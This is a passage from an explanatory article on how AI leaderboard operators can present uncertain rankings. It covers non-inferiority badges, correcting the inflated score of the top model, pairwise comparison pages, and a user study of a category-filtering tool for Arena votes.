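Both challengers are in the top set, but Y could be 25 points behind. An operator could reserve its badge for models shown to be within 10 points of the leader, as in a non-inferiority test. Y would then need more votes to qualify. But the badge would cover fewer models, and if a new leader had few votes, possibly no other model could be shown to be close enough. A minimum number of votes would be simpler to explain, though it would delay good new models.

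### If the public needs one number

A journalist with room for one sentence, or a buyer with no time to compare intervals, will probably want a single winner. The operator can name the model with the highest score and say how strong the evidence is in a sentence short enough for most news reports, such as "Carbon leads, but its lead over Argon is too small to confirm." If the operator didn't name the leader, it would be withholding its best guess, and someone else would name one instead.

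The leaders' score can also be made more accurate. The top score out of many tends to be a lucky one, even if every developer submits only one model. To estimate the effect, Xu and colleagues took the winner of each trial and measured how far its score on the drawn tasks exceeded its score on all 500. They averaged these differences and multiplied the average by √(268/500), or about 0.73, because scores on fewer tasks are noisier. Subtracting the resulting 0.9 percentage points lowers the leaders' score from 79.2% to 78.3%.

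The researchers checked the method by splitting benchmarks in half, ranking the models on one half and scoring them again on the other. The method reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. For SWE-bench Verified, the correction is larger than many widely reported advances. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

A corrected score is still a single number, so it is just as convenient for the reader. But it doesn't establish the order of the models, because the correction depends on a model's place on the list and is the same for the two models tied for first.

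### Comparing two models and filtering by group

Many readers already use one model and want to know whether another is better. A comparison page could show them the gap between the two scores, its interval and the expected share of votes for each model. For example, Carbon leads Muse Wonder by 15 points, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 27 if the errors in their scores are independent. That lead means voters should prefer Carbon about 52% of the time, with a plausible range of 50.4% to 53.9%. The page could also show the direct votes between the models and mark any user group or type of task for which the order reverses.

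This is the clearest display for a single decision, but the reader has to know which two models to compare. A reader who compares many pairs also needs the stricter test, which corrects for every pair on the list. Carbon's lead over Muse Wonder would fail that test. The page could show both results, but it would then need an explanation of why they differ.

Filters help readers whose tasks differ from the average, and Arena already offers them as expert and occupational lists. The National Research Council's data went to an independent website, PhDs.org, where users could rank programmes by their own weights, according to the National Academies' *Assessment of U.S. Doctoral Programs Released*.

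Jung and colleagues built a similar tool for Arena votes. A user selects categories of prompts and can give some of them double weight, and the ranking updates immediately. A table shows each model's win rate in each category, and clicking a cell shows the prompts behind it. Ten people who had developed or evaluated AI each used the tool in a 45-minute session to choose one of ten models for a particular job.

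Several participants allowed for uncertainty even without a partial order. One dismissed Kimi's 100% win rate in one mathematics education category because it came from few votes. Another added related categories to get more evidence. A participant working on mathematics education gave little weight to a model's poor results in comparing decimals, because students could compare decimals themselves.

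The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the tool led to better choices, and its participants knew more about AI than most readers of a leaderboard. Someone less careful might have picked Kimi. The tool shows error ranges only when the user points at a cell, so a small category can look as reliable as a large one. Always showing the ranges would make the table more crowded, but a user who narrows the votes to a few dozen would immediately see how uncertain the results are.
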